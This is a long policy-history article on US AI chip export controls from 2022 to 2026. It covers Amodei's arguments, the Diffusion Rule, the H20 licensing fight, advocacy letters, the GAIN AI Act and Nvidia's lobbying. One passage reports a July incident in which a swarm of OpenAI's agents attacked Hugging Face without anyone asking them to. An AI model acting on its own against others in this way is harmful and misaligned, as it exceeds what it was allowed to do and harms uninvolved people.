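Amodei also told ChinaTalk that even a short lead might be useful if it kept the most dangerous models in the hands of companies that one government could regulate. Congress can pass a law that binds Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, so each would know that the others had to take the same precautions. Nothing similar exists between the United States and China. He counted three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company, DeepSeek. DeepSeek's place in that group would depend on how many chips it could get.

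Export controls do not reduce the number of American developers, though. They may make a law easier to design, but Congress still has to pass it, which is the hardest part for this argument. Amodei conceded in *The Adolescence of Technology* that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest regulation he wanted. Without a law, controls leave several American companies racing one another with less foreign competition.

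The case for chip controls is stronger if the threat of Chinese competition is what stops Congress from regulating AI. Opponents of regulation often say that if America slows down, China will jump ahead. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". Controls would weaken it by making it harder for China to do so. But this helps only if the politicians who use the argument believe it. Some may oppose regulation for other reasons and would find another objection.

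### Keeping powerful AI from the Chinese government

The arguments so far are about accidents and careless development. Another argument is that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI to oppress people at home and dominate other countries, even if the technology worked as intended.

Amodei reasons that dictators today need soldiers, police and censors to carry out their orders, and that these people sometimes refuse, whereas swarms of autonomous drones would not. AI could also read a whole population's communications and identify people who were turning against the government. He worries most about China because it has strong AI companies, an autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance system.

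In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei described two possible worlds in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, it and the United States would both have extremely capable AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and they might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips worth roughly $1 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide a trade of that size but not one of $10 billion or $100 billion, so leaks on DeepSeek's scale did not show that the controls had failed.

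Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar view in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

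The argument depends heavily on how soon powerful AI arrives. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. If he is right, the controls need to hold for only a few years. If powerful AI takes until the late 2030s, China may have its own chips by then, and the influence that the United States gave up in 2022 may look more valuable than the delay.

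The case for chip controls also assumes that democracies can be trusted with the power of advanced AI. Amodei supports the controls but is not fully sure of this. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of worries, because AI could help their governments get around the safeguards that keep armies and intelligence agencies from turning on citizens. AI companies, including his own, come fourth. In *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, a 404 Media writer said he would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if he had to, but that these were not really the only choices.

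This argument is in some tension with the plan to give up some of a lead for the sake of safety, because a government that hopes to turn a temporary advantage into lasting dominance has a strong reason to keep all of it.

### Preparing for a treaty

Some people support chip measures because they want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI, an activist group, asks for such a halt, enforced by a treaty that China would also sign. The signatories would need to know that nobody was training a forbidden model in secret. Since they could not inspect every laptop and hard drive, they would look for large groups of chips.

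Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that tags letting governments track chips would be a key technology for monitoring a future pause, and would "incidentally" make it much easier to end smuggling. Work done now for one purpose could later serve the other. The international registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss would also serve both purposes.

There are two problems with this. China might not trust a tracking system that the United States built to enforce sanctions against it, even if the technology worked perfectly. American tracking also covers only American chips. If the controls keep those chips out of China, Chinese companies will install chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, leaving more of China's compute outside any registry based on American hardware. Someone who cares mainly about a future treaty might therefore prefer to sell China chips with trackers in them, which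 is the opposite of what most chip campaigners want.

Amodei doubted in 2025 that such a treaty was possible. He told ChinaTalk that the evidence for catastrophic risk was not yet strong enough to make two superpowers give up the technology, and that people who wanted a pause should first work on producing that evidence.

Aschenbrenner wanted to build as fast as possible, Amodei wanted to build more carefully while staying ahead, and PauseAI wanted to stop, but all three could see some benefit in tracking chips better. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the safety community was splitting over such questions. He describes one camp as believing that superintelligence is inevitable and therefore wanting its own side to build it first. He also saw national security, safety and technology circles take up what Amodei calls the "entente", a strategy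 in which democracies develop AI quickly together and keep the best chips from their rivals. Amodei had proposed it in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and credited the idea to a RAND draft.

People with such different goals can cooperate as long as the rules apply only to China. They would probably disagree over a proposal to monitor or limit American data centres, because a pause would require such measures and Aschenbrenner's programme could hardly allow them.

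### Whether anyone has promised to use the lead

The plan to use a lead for safety could work only if someone eventually used it that way. In 2023 and 2024, BIS could restrict chips, but it did not ask American companies to do anything with the time they gained. Amodei offered his six months as an illustration in an interview and did not promise it.

No single company can really make that promise, because the lead over China belongs to the whole American industry. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI and Google could carry on. Using the national lead to pause would take either a law or an agreement among the main developers.

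In September 2026 Amodei called for both. He was reacting to the faster progress of that summer and to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that democracies limit the rate of unchecked AI progress and then seek coordination with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". But the only step Anthropic committed to on its own was giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company. Such access lets evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety promises, but it does not commit the company to slowing down.

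Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards following this framework, and he hoped to formalize those steps over time. He still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, and wanted the United States to keep its export controls while seeking to coordinate with China on safety.

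This is much closer to a plan for using the lead than anything Amodei offered in 2025, but it is still mostly a proposal. The White House has taken up some of the milder parts. Amodei notes that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The White House has also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But in September President Trump opposed calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

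### Why the public case was about national security

In public, safety advocates mostly argued for chip controls on other grounds. In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made the case to the incoming administration in The Wall Street Journal. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) opened with the need to lead the world in AI "to preserve national security". Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the 2022 rule in the White House and later joined Anthropic, testified to the Senate in December 2025. He said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI (Chhabra, 2025). He also criticised the administration he had served in for not acting quickly or decisively enough to extend America's lead.

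The law was part of the reason. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, so anyone asking BIS for a stricter rule has to explain how it would serve those purposes. The fear that an American company might lose control of its own model does not obviously justify stopping Nvidia from selling chips to Alibaba.

The argument also suited policymakers in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," and called this an open secret in the capital. Transformer criticizes the idea of an AI race, but its main funder, Open Philanthropy, also paid for much of the research behind the controls.

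Opponents of safety rules had also argued that regulation would help China. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Advocates who backed export controls could answer that they took competition with China more seriously than the companies that wanted to sell it chips. Alexander makes this argument at length in Astral Codex Ten, pointing out that some of the loudest critics of safety rules also supported Nvidia's exports.

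Warnings about catastrophe had become less welcome. Amodei believes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent voices on AI risk, and that their quasi-religious language provoked a backlash. He wanted advocates to discuss the risks in a sober way that could survive changes in political fashion. This comes close to explaining the language used in the chip campaigns, although he was writing about AI risks in general.

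For some supporters of the controls, the security argument was both sincere and useful. Amodei said in 2025 that he had long believed the United States should stay ahead of China but had not talked about it until then, and his essays describe Chinese AI power as a danger in its own right. Others cared mainly about preventing accidents or reaching a treaty, and the public case left out their reason for supporting the controls.

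The choice of argument also affected what politicians thought they were supporting. Under the safety argument, a country should give up part of its lead by slowing down. A senator who votes for controls to beat China has no reason to give up any of that lead, and may see a proposal to slow down as a threat to what the controls were meant to protect.

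## January–August 2025: The Diffusion Rule, the H20 chip and the alliance with China hawks

In mid-January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, the Biden administration released its broadest chip controls. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, set terms for exporting AI chips to every country. The Commerce Department gave companies until 15 May to comply, which left Trump's officials to decide whether companies would have to follow the rule.

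### Three tiers of countries

Since 2023, exporters had needed licences to send top AI chips to several Middle Eastern countries. US officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips there or buying them through shell companies. Negotiating each deal separately was slow. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got its Nvidia chips only after months of talks, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. The Diffusion Rule was meant to replace many of these negotiations with standard terms for three groups of countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025).

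| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Essentially unlimited |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Mexico and Poland | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or twice that under an agreement with Washington |
| 3 | China, Russia and other adversaries | Effectively none, as before |

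Companies could exceed the tier-two caps if they accepted conditions. An American cloud company such as Microsoft could get blanket permission to build in most countries if it kept at least half its computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside tier one, and no more than 7 percent in any single tier-two country. A company based in tier two could apply for a similar status by making verifiable commitments on physical and cyber security and promising not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. Its chips would then no longer count towards its country's cap.

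The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. It limited exports of the weights of the most powerful proprietary models, though no model exceeded the threshold at the time. After a year, companies storing such weights abroad would have to meet security standards.

ARI had asked for limits on chips and model weights shortly before the rule came out. Its president, Brad Carson, said, "We have to play hardball with our adversaries on AI" (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*). The House China committee also urged the administration to go ahead, and Amodei and Pottinger praised the approach in their Wall Street Journal article.

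Nvidia attacked the rule in public, which was new for a company that had usually left such arguments to trade associations. In one blog post, its head of government affairs called the rule "misguided" and praised the first Trump administration (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*). Oracle, which sells cloud computing, called it the most destructive rule ever to hit the American technology industry. But Oracle also wrote in *America Last* (2025) that American industry "does not oppose greater export controls in this space". The dispute at this point was mostly about sales to the rest of the world.

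Both companies had a lot of money at stake, but they also objected on strategic grounds, expecting countries that could not get enough American chips to buy Chinese ones instead. Biden officials replied that China was still importing, stockpiling and smuggling chips for its own use and had few to spare. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment commentary accepted that this was true for the time being but warned that American leverage might weaken as Chinese production grew, and that countries in the middle tier might resent the terms.

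### Why the H20 mattered

The Diffusion Rule did not stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20. The chip fell below the 2023 limits on processing power, but its fast memory made it strong at inference.

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. If the chip is serving only one user, it spends most of its time reading. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, while the H100, which China could not legally buy, reads about 3.35. By this measure the H20 is roughly 20 percent faster, although it has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* also gives the H20 a 20 percent advantage for inference.

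The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once. Each time the chip reads the model's weights, it can use them for several people's answers, so processing power becomes the limit again. ARI's claim that the H20 was "significantly more powerful" than the H100 at inference was therefore too strong as a general statement.

Inference had also become a way to improve models. To train a "reasoning" model such as DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, developers use inference to generate many attempts at the same problem, then reward the attempts that worked. They also use inference to write training material for other models and to let models work longer on hard questions.

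Chinese companies received about a million H20s in 2024. In early 2025 they ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, partly because they expected Washington to ban the chip.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

In February, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator Josh Hawley called for controls on the H20. In March, Anthropic asked the administration to close what it called a "loophole", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). ARI meanwhile opposed cuts to BIS, the agency that would have to enforce any ban. It cited reports that BIS had only two inspection officers for all of China, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025).

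Officials had been preparing H20 controls for months. But on 9 April, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that the White House had put the plan on hold. Jensen Huang had attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida resort, and one source said Nvidia had promised new investment in American data centres. Any pause was brief, because the government told Nvidia the same day that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China.

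On 11 April, before this was public, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asking them to restrict the H20 before Nvidia could fill the rush of orders. Carson, the sole signatory, argued that the chips would help China overtake the United States in AI. He also suggested that a ban would give the administration "additional leverage" in its trade dispute with China, which had just restricted exports of rare earth elements.

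Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement, which also covered AMD's MI308, on 15 April and said it would take charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. According to Nvidia (2025), the government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its links to other chips or a combination of the two, so officials had started to control the features that made the H20 good. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Institute for Progress argued the same day that Tencent had already put H20s into a cluster that very likely broke the existing supercomputer rules.

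ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, called the restriction "a smart move", and ARI pointed out that it had asked for one the week before (see MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*). But its letter can't have prompted the decision, because the government had told Nvidia two days before the letter. The House China committee later noted that the ban "closely followed" its April report on DeepSeek. That is equally weak evidence of influence, since the controls had been in preparation for months. The earlier pressure from Congress and Anthropic might have mattered, but there is no good evidence either way.

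### Anthropic, Nvidia and the "tall tales"

At the end of April, Anthropic asked the administration to keep the Diffusion Rule and tighten it. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) proposed more money for BIS to enforce its rules and more chips for tier-two countries that signed agreements to prevent smuggling. It also proposed shrinking an exemption for small orders, which let a buyer in a tier-two country order up to about 1,700 H100s, worth some $40 million, without a licence. These orders did not count towards the country's cap, although thirty of them would equal the entire cap.

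Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed others with live lobsters. Nvidia responded that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way (Nolan 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*).

Both stories came from press reports that Anthropic cited in the footnotes to its full submission, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). But the woman who faked a pregnancy was carrying more than 200 Intel processors for ordinary computers. The lobsters did travel with Nvidia graphics processors, though the citation does not show that these were the kind used in data centres. Another of Anthropic's cases involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each, when an H100 cost more than $20,000. So Nvidia was right that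 these examples provided little evidence about AI chips. But it did not address Anthropic's more serious example, in which Singaporean prosecutors alleged fraud over $390 million worth of servers.

Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any single company's interest. But Anthropic stood to gain from export controls, through weaker Chinese competitors and possibly a larger supply of chips. Its submission describes American developers as short of chips, and those that Nvidia cannot sell to China may become available to companies like Anthropic.

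But not everything Anthropic supported was to its advantage. The limits on model weights would have applied to its own future models, and the rule would have restricted where American companies could build. Its stated reasons also match what Amodei was writing elsewhere. Anthropic expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or 2027, and argued that whoever built it first would gain a decisive advantage. The submission also cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, which had given better advice on key steps towards a biological weapon than earlier models but still made several critical errors. The company used this danger as a reason to keep the technology out of "the wrong hands", by which it meant America's adversaries. Because its beliefs and its commercial interest led to the same policy, it is unclear from the submission which counted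 for more.

Anthropic did not get what it asked for, and not all China hawks agreed with it. Republican senators had asked Lutnick in an April letter to withdraw the rule before the deadline (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Huang told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that if the rule took effect unchanged, American chipmakers would have to retreat from the rest of the world, as they were already doing in China.

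On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would not enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. The department promised a replacement and, in the meantime, issued guidance on diversion and warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. The same month, lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks.

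### The July reversal

In mid-July Nvidia announced that the administration would let it sell the H20 in China again. US officials said this was part of an agreement reached in trade talks with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision*.

Kessler had told Congress in June that BIS did not impose controls to gain leverage in trade negotiations. Yet in July, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both called the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip", as the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) complained. This was awkward for ARI, because Carson had recommended the ban in April partly as a source of leverage, and a government that uses a restriction as leverage has to be willing to lift it.

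The administration also defended the sales on grounds that did not depend on the trade deal. Huang had personally lobbied Trump, arguing that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, agreed and called the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip". Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, also argued for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

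The case for keeping China dependent on Nvidia starts from a problem CSIS pointed out in 2022, which is that blocking chip sales sends Chinese customers' money to Nvidia's Chinese competitors. If those customers can buy a good Nvidia chip, even one well behind the best, many will stay with CUDA, Nvidia's software. Nvidia then earns the revenue, Huawei has a harder time finding customers, and the United States can still cut China off later.

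This argument depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The Commerce Department expected it to produce at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, far fewer than the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, H20 sales don't take customers away from it and mostly add to China's computing power. The argument is stronger over a longer period, since programmers who learn CUDA now may still want Nvidia chips when Huawei has more to sell.

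The Chinese government can also interfere with the plan. Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, who soon told developers not to buy the H20, according to Phenomenal World. A government determined to become self-sufficient can steer buyers to Huawei even when Nvidia's chips are on sale.

Sacks had a point about the chip's age, though. According to figures in Anthropic's submission, Huawei's Ascend 910C could perform 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, more than five times the H20's 148 trillion. The H20's advantages were its memory, its software and Nvidia's ability to make it in large numbers. Huawei's chips were also less reliable. The Financial Times reported in August that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on them.

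### Twenty signatures

On 28 July Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published a letter asking Lutnick to reverse the decision, this time with 19 co-signers alongside Carson. The best known were Matt Pottinger and Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency. Others included David Feith and Liza Tobin, who had worked on the National Security Council, and Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress also signed, as did Michael Brown of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose Center for Data Innovation took the opposing side.

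Half of the signers listed a former government post or a military rank beside their names. The rest included the hedge fund manager Kyle Bass and Julius Krein of the magazine American Affairs. Ten days later, Carson described the group to Congress as "20 former national security officials", which was not quite accurate.

Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, signed too. He and Carson, a former Democratic congressman, made the same request for different reasons. Carson was concerned that chips were the bottleneck holding back Chinese AI, which the Chinese military would go on to use. Cass thought American business was repeating a familiar mistake. He said executives had transferred technology to China in the hope of a lasting position there and "were duped, and then discarded" once China had its own alternatives. He believed the H20 sales would raise the share prices of multinational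 companies at the expense of the United States. MacKenzie printed both statements in *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*.

ARI published the letter on its own site and promoted it. The former officials gave it authority that ARI, an AI policy group founded only a few years earlier, did not have, and Cass could appeal to Republicans who distrusted large corporations. The coalition was practical because the letter asked for one decision about one chip, so its members did not have to agree about the long-term future of AI.

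On 7 August Carson wrote again, this time alone, asking three Republican committee chairmen to hold a hearing on chip smuggling and on what Nvidia had known about it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). The Financial Times had estimated that at least $1 billion worth of advanced chips had reached China illegally that year. Carson drew on Nvidia's reply to Anthropic, arguing that if the company's hardware was too large and heavy to hide easily, it should have noticed that so much of it was going missing.

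The letters used different arguments:

| Argument | 11 April | 28 July | 7 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips strengthen Chinese AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China's military will benefit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chips for China mean fewer for American companies | No | Yes | No |
| A ban gives leverage in trade talks | Yes | No | No |
| AI could escape human control or cause an accident | No | No | No |

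The July signatories ended their letter by saying that the H20 was "not a question of trade" but of national security. They also warned that conceding would make the United States look less resolute and encourage China to ask for more. Five Democratic senators, led by Chuck Schumer, sent a separate letter that objected to offering technological advantages as concessions.

The argument about scarce chips had some weaknesses. The signatories pointed out that the H20 used many of the same components and factories as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American companies were struggling to buy. That was reasonable for future production, but Nvidia could not turn the H20s already in its warehouses into Blackwells. The signatories also cited research showing that meeting forecast American data centre demand would require 90 percent of the world's chips through 2030, but this could just as easily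 mean the forecasts were too high.

The argument was also an odd one for anyone whose main worry was AI itself, because it meant having the government direct more computing power to American developers so that they could move faster. None of the letters proposed that those developers do anything in return, such as test their models more carefully or use part of their lead to slow down.

### A share of the sales

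The administration did not reverse its decision. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The deal may have violated ECRA's ban on licence fees, and by the end of the month the government had not published a rule for collecting the money.

The payment to the Treasury was also hard to reconcile with either side's case. It did nothing to prevent any help the H20 might give the Chinese military, and the government had no security reason to require a licence if the chip was harmless. BIS eventually approved H20 exports only in limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress.

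John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, sought a compromise. In July he had opposed the reversal, arguing that officials should compare the H20 with what Chinese companies could make in large numbers, not with Nvidia's best chips (see the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025)). In a letter of 25 August from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he accepted that keeping China dependent on American hardware was a legitimate goal. He proposed letting Nvidia sell chips up to slightly better than the best that China could produce at a "commercially relevant scale", a limit that would rise as Chinese chips improved. He also proposed capping China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's, so that China could not make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

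The cap alone would still have allowed American companies to sell many chips to China. Moolenaar estimated that American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips in 2025. If all chips were equally powerful and the cap applied to a single year, China could have had 1.4 million. Huawei would have supplied at most 200,000 of them, leaving 1.2 million for American companies to sell, close to the number of H20s China had ordered.

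So a lot would have depended on the limit for individual chips and on whether Huawei was making the 910C at a commercially relevant scale. If it was, the formula could have allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip with more than five times the H20's processing power. Moolenaar left it to the intelligence agencies to judge the scale of Huawei's production in an annual assessment.

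## September–December 2025: The GAIN AI Act and Nvidia's campaign against "doomers"

Moolenaar's compromise would have tied chip sales to what China could make for itself. The following week, on 2 September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the amendment, AI chips could go to China only after American buyers had the chance to buy them.

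### What a seller would have had to certify

The text of the amendment is in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). A company that wanted a licence to send advanced AI chips to a country of concern would have had to certify that:

- it had offered the chips to American buyers at the same price, waited at least 15 business days and given preference to any who asked for them;
- it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a "comparable" one;
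- it could not foresee the sale causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers;
- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

Under the amendment, BIS would have had to reject any application without this certificate, and could still have rejected one that included it.

The backlog condition would probably have mattered more than American buyers' right of first refusal. American AI companies have little reason to buy an H20 when they can legally buy a much better chip, so Nvidia could have offered its H20s at home, found few buyers and sold them to China. But if American companies were waiting for Blackwell chips, and officials considered those comparable to H20s, Nvidia could not have sold the H20s to China until it had cleared the backlog. A later version, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), made this more likely by describing a comparable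 chip as one with a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply".

Banks introduced that version as a separate bill on 6 November. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, had introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) a week earlier, with much the same terms. The new Senate text differed from the September amendment in several ways:

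| | Amendment of 2 September | Senate bill of 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Exports that need a licence | To any country outside three groups on BIS's lists | To companies based in countries of concern, or whose parent company is |
| Chips not made for data centres | Included if fast enough | Excluded |
| Notice to American buyers | Must give price and quantity | Need not reveal prices, customers or contract terms |
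| "Trusted" American companies | No exemption | Exempt from some existing licence rules when they use chips in other countries |

The November bill also defined a backlog as American orders that the seller could not fill within "commercially standard" production and delivery times. The Brookings commentary *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) makes this wording one of its main complaints, because regulators and companies could easily disagree about what is standard. If everyone in the industry waits a year for chips, a customer who has waited 11 months may not be part of a backlog. BIS, part of an administration that opposed the bill, would have had to settle the question in regulations, which could have made the provision close to a ban or little more than extra paperwork.

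### Scarcity and "America First"

The amendment's supporters mostly argued that there were not enough chips. On 9 September Brad Carson of ARI and Oren Cass of American Compass, who had both signed the July letter on the H20, wrote to the Senate's leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025)). They noted that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked up for about the next 12 months. Some analysts expected a shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, to last through 2028. Chips for China need the same packaging lines and memory, so selling more of them would leave fewer for American companies. Carson and Cass called the bill "an America First pro-innovation, market-based approach".

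They also quoted Jensen Huang, who had told investors in August, "Everything's sold out." They argued that if this was wrong and chips were plentiful, Nvidia could easily fill its American orders and then sell to China, so the bill would cost it nothing.

This is a good reply, but it leaves out the procedure's drawbacks for American chipmakers. A Chinese customer would negotiate knowing that an American buyer could take the chips at the last moment. Brookings warns that this would push down the price of American chips, and that foreign chipmakers could exploit the public notices of pending sales when negotiating with buyers.

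The evidence for a shortage was mixed. According to Transformer, Nvidia later softened Huang's remark by distinguishing between selling chips and renting them in the cloud. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, thought a wait of several months might be normal for such complicated products. Gregory Allen of CSIS disagreed. He said Nvidia had always had many more willing customers than chips since 2022, so every chip sold to China would otherwise have gone to a buyer elsewhere.

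Some of the largest American customers seemed to be limited more by electricity than by chips. In late October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that "maybe the bottleneck is power". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said her company had been short of space or electricity, rather than chips, for the past few years. Small companies might still have struggled to get chips, since Microsoft could have more than it could plug in while a startup waited months to rent some. But if startups were waiting because cloud companies had run out of electricity, keeping chips out of China would not have helped them much.

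ARI organised another letter around the end of October, the week Trump met President Xi for trade talks and discussed chip sales. The signers included Matt Pottinger, Stewart Baker and David Feith, who had signed in July, and Chris McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 controls. In *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, MacKenzie quotes Carson as saying that "if we want our labs to develop the best AI", the easy solution was to sell them the chips first.

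### Nvidia's answer

An Nvidia spokesperson denied the problem, saying "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. The company posted on X that selling the H20 had "no impact" on its ability to supply other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told Transformer that this made little sense because the H20 and Nvidia's better chips share components and factories, the same reason given in the July letter.

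Nvidia also said the bill would "restrict competition worldwide in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips", and compared it to Biden's Diffusion Rule. Carson and Cass had assured senators that the bill put "no restrictions" on exports to partners and allies. The amendment that Banks filed in September does not fully support this. It would have given Americans first refusal only on chips bound for countries of concern, but it would have required exporters to get a licence for every country outside the three listed groups. It also covered fast chips whether or not they were made for data centres. Nvidia therefore had a point about the September text, but the November bill dealt with both complaints by limiting its new licence requirement to companies tied to countries of concern and excluding chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

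Nvidia spent much more on lobbying than it had before. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), which draws on federal filings, shows Nvidia's spending rising from $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.9 million in the third. Legis1 gives a 2025 total of $3.46 million, which appears to cover the year up to September, and Quiver Quantitative lists a Senate filing of $1.46 million for the last three months. Together these make about $4.9 million for the year, close to the $4.97 million given by the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government.

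Nvidia also hired outside lobbying firms. One of them, BGR Government Affairs (2026), reported $120,000 from Nvidia for the last quarter of 2025 and listed two former aides to Senator Roger Wicker among its lobbyists on the account. Wicker chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and had put the GAIN AI Act into his package of amendments. The filing does not show whether the former aides discussed the bill with him. Nvidia's own total may already include its payments to such firms, so adding them could double-count the money.

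These sums were not large by the industry's standards. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Amazon's 2025 lobbying at $17.89 million and Microsoft's at $9.36 million, and both companies eventually supported the bill. The totals cover many subjects, so they don't show how much any company spent on the bill itself. But Nvidia clearly did not win by outspending the bill's supporters.

### Whether "doomers" were behind the bill

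In September 2025 The New York Times reported that Nvidia was attacking the proposed rules in Washington as left-wing paranoia spread by "AI doomers", an insulting term for people who think AI could destroy humanity. Both Nvidia's critics and its allies associated the term with effective altruism. In public, Nvidia used the phrase "doomer science fiction" about the Diffusion Rule rather than the GAIN AI Act. But the same statement accused "pundits" of "feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply", so readers could easily connect the rule and the Act.

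Nvidia was right that safety groups were involved. ARI had publicly supported the measure since it appeared in the Senate's draft, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund defended it in the press. Axios reported that Anthropic lobbied on it during the third quarter. Nvidia could also fairly suspect that some of these supporters had unstated reasons, since the September letter, like ARI's letters on the H20, contains nothing about AI escaping human control.

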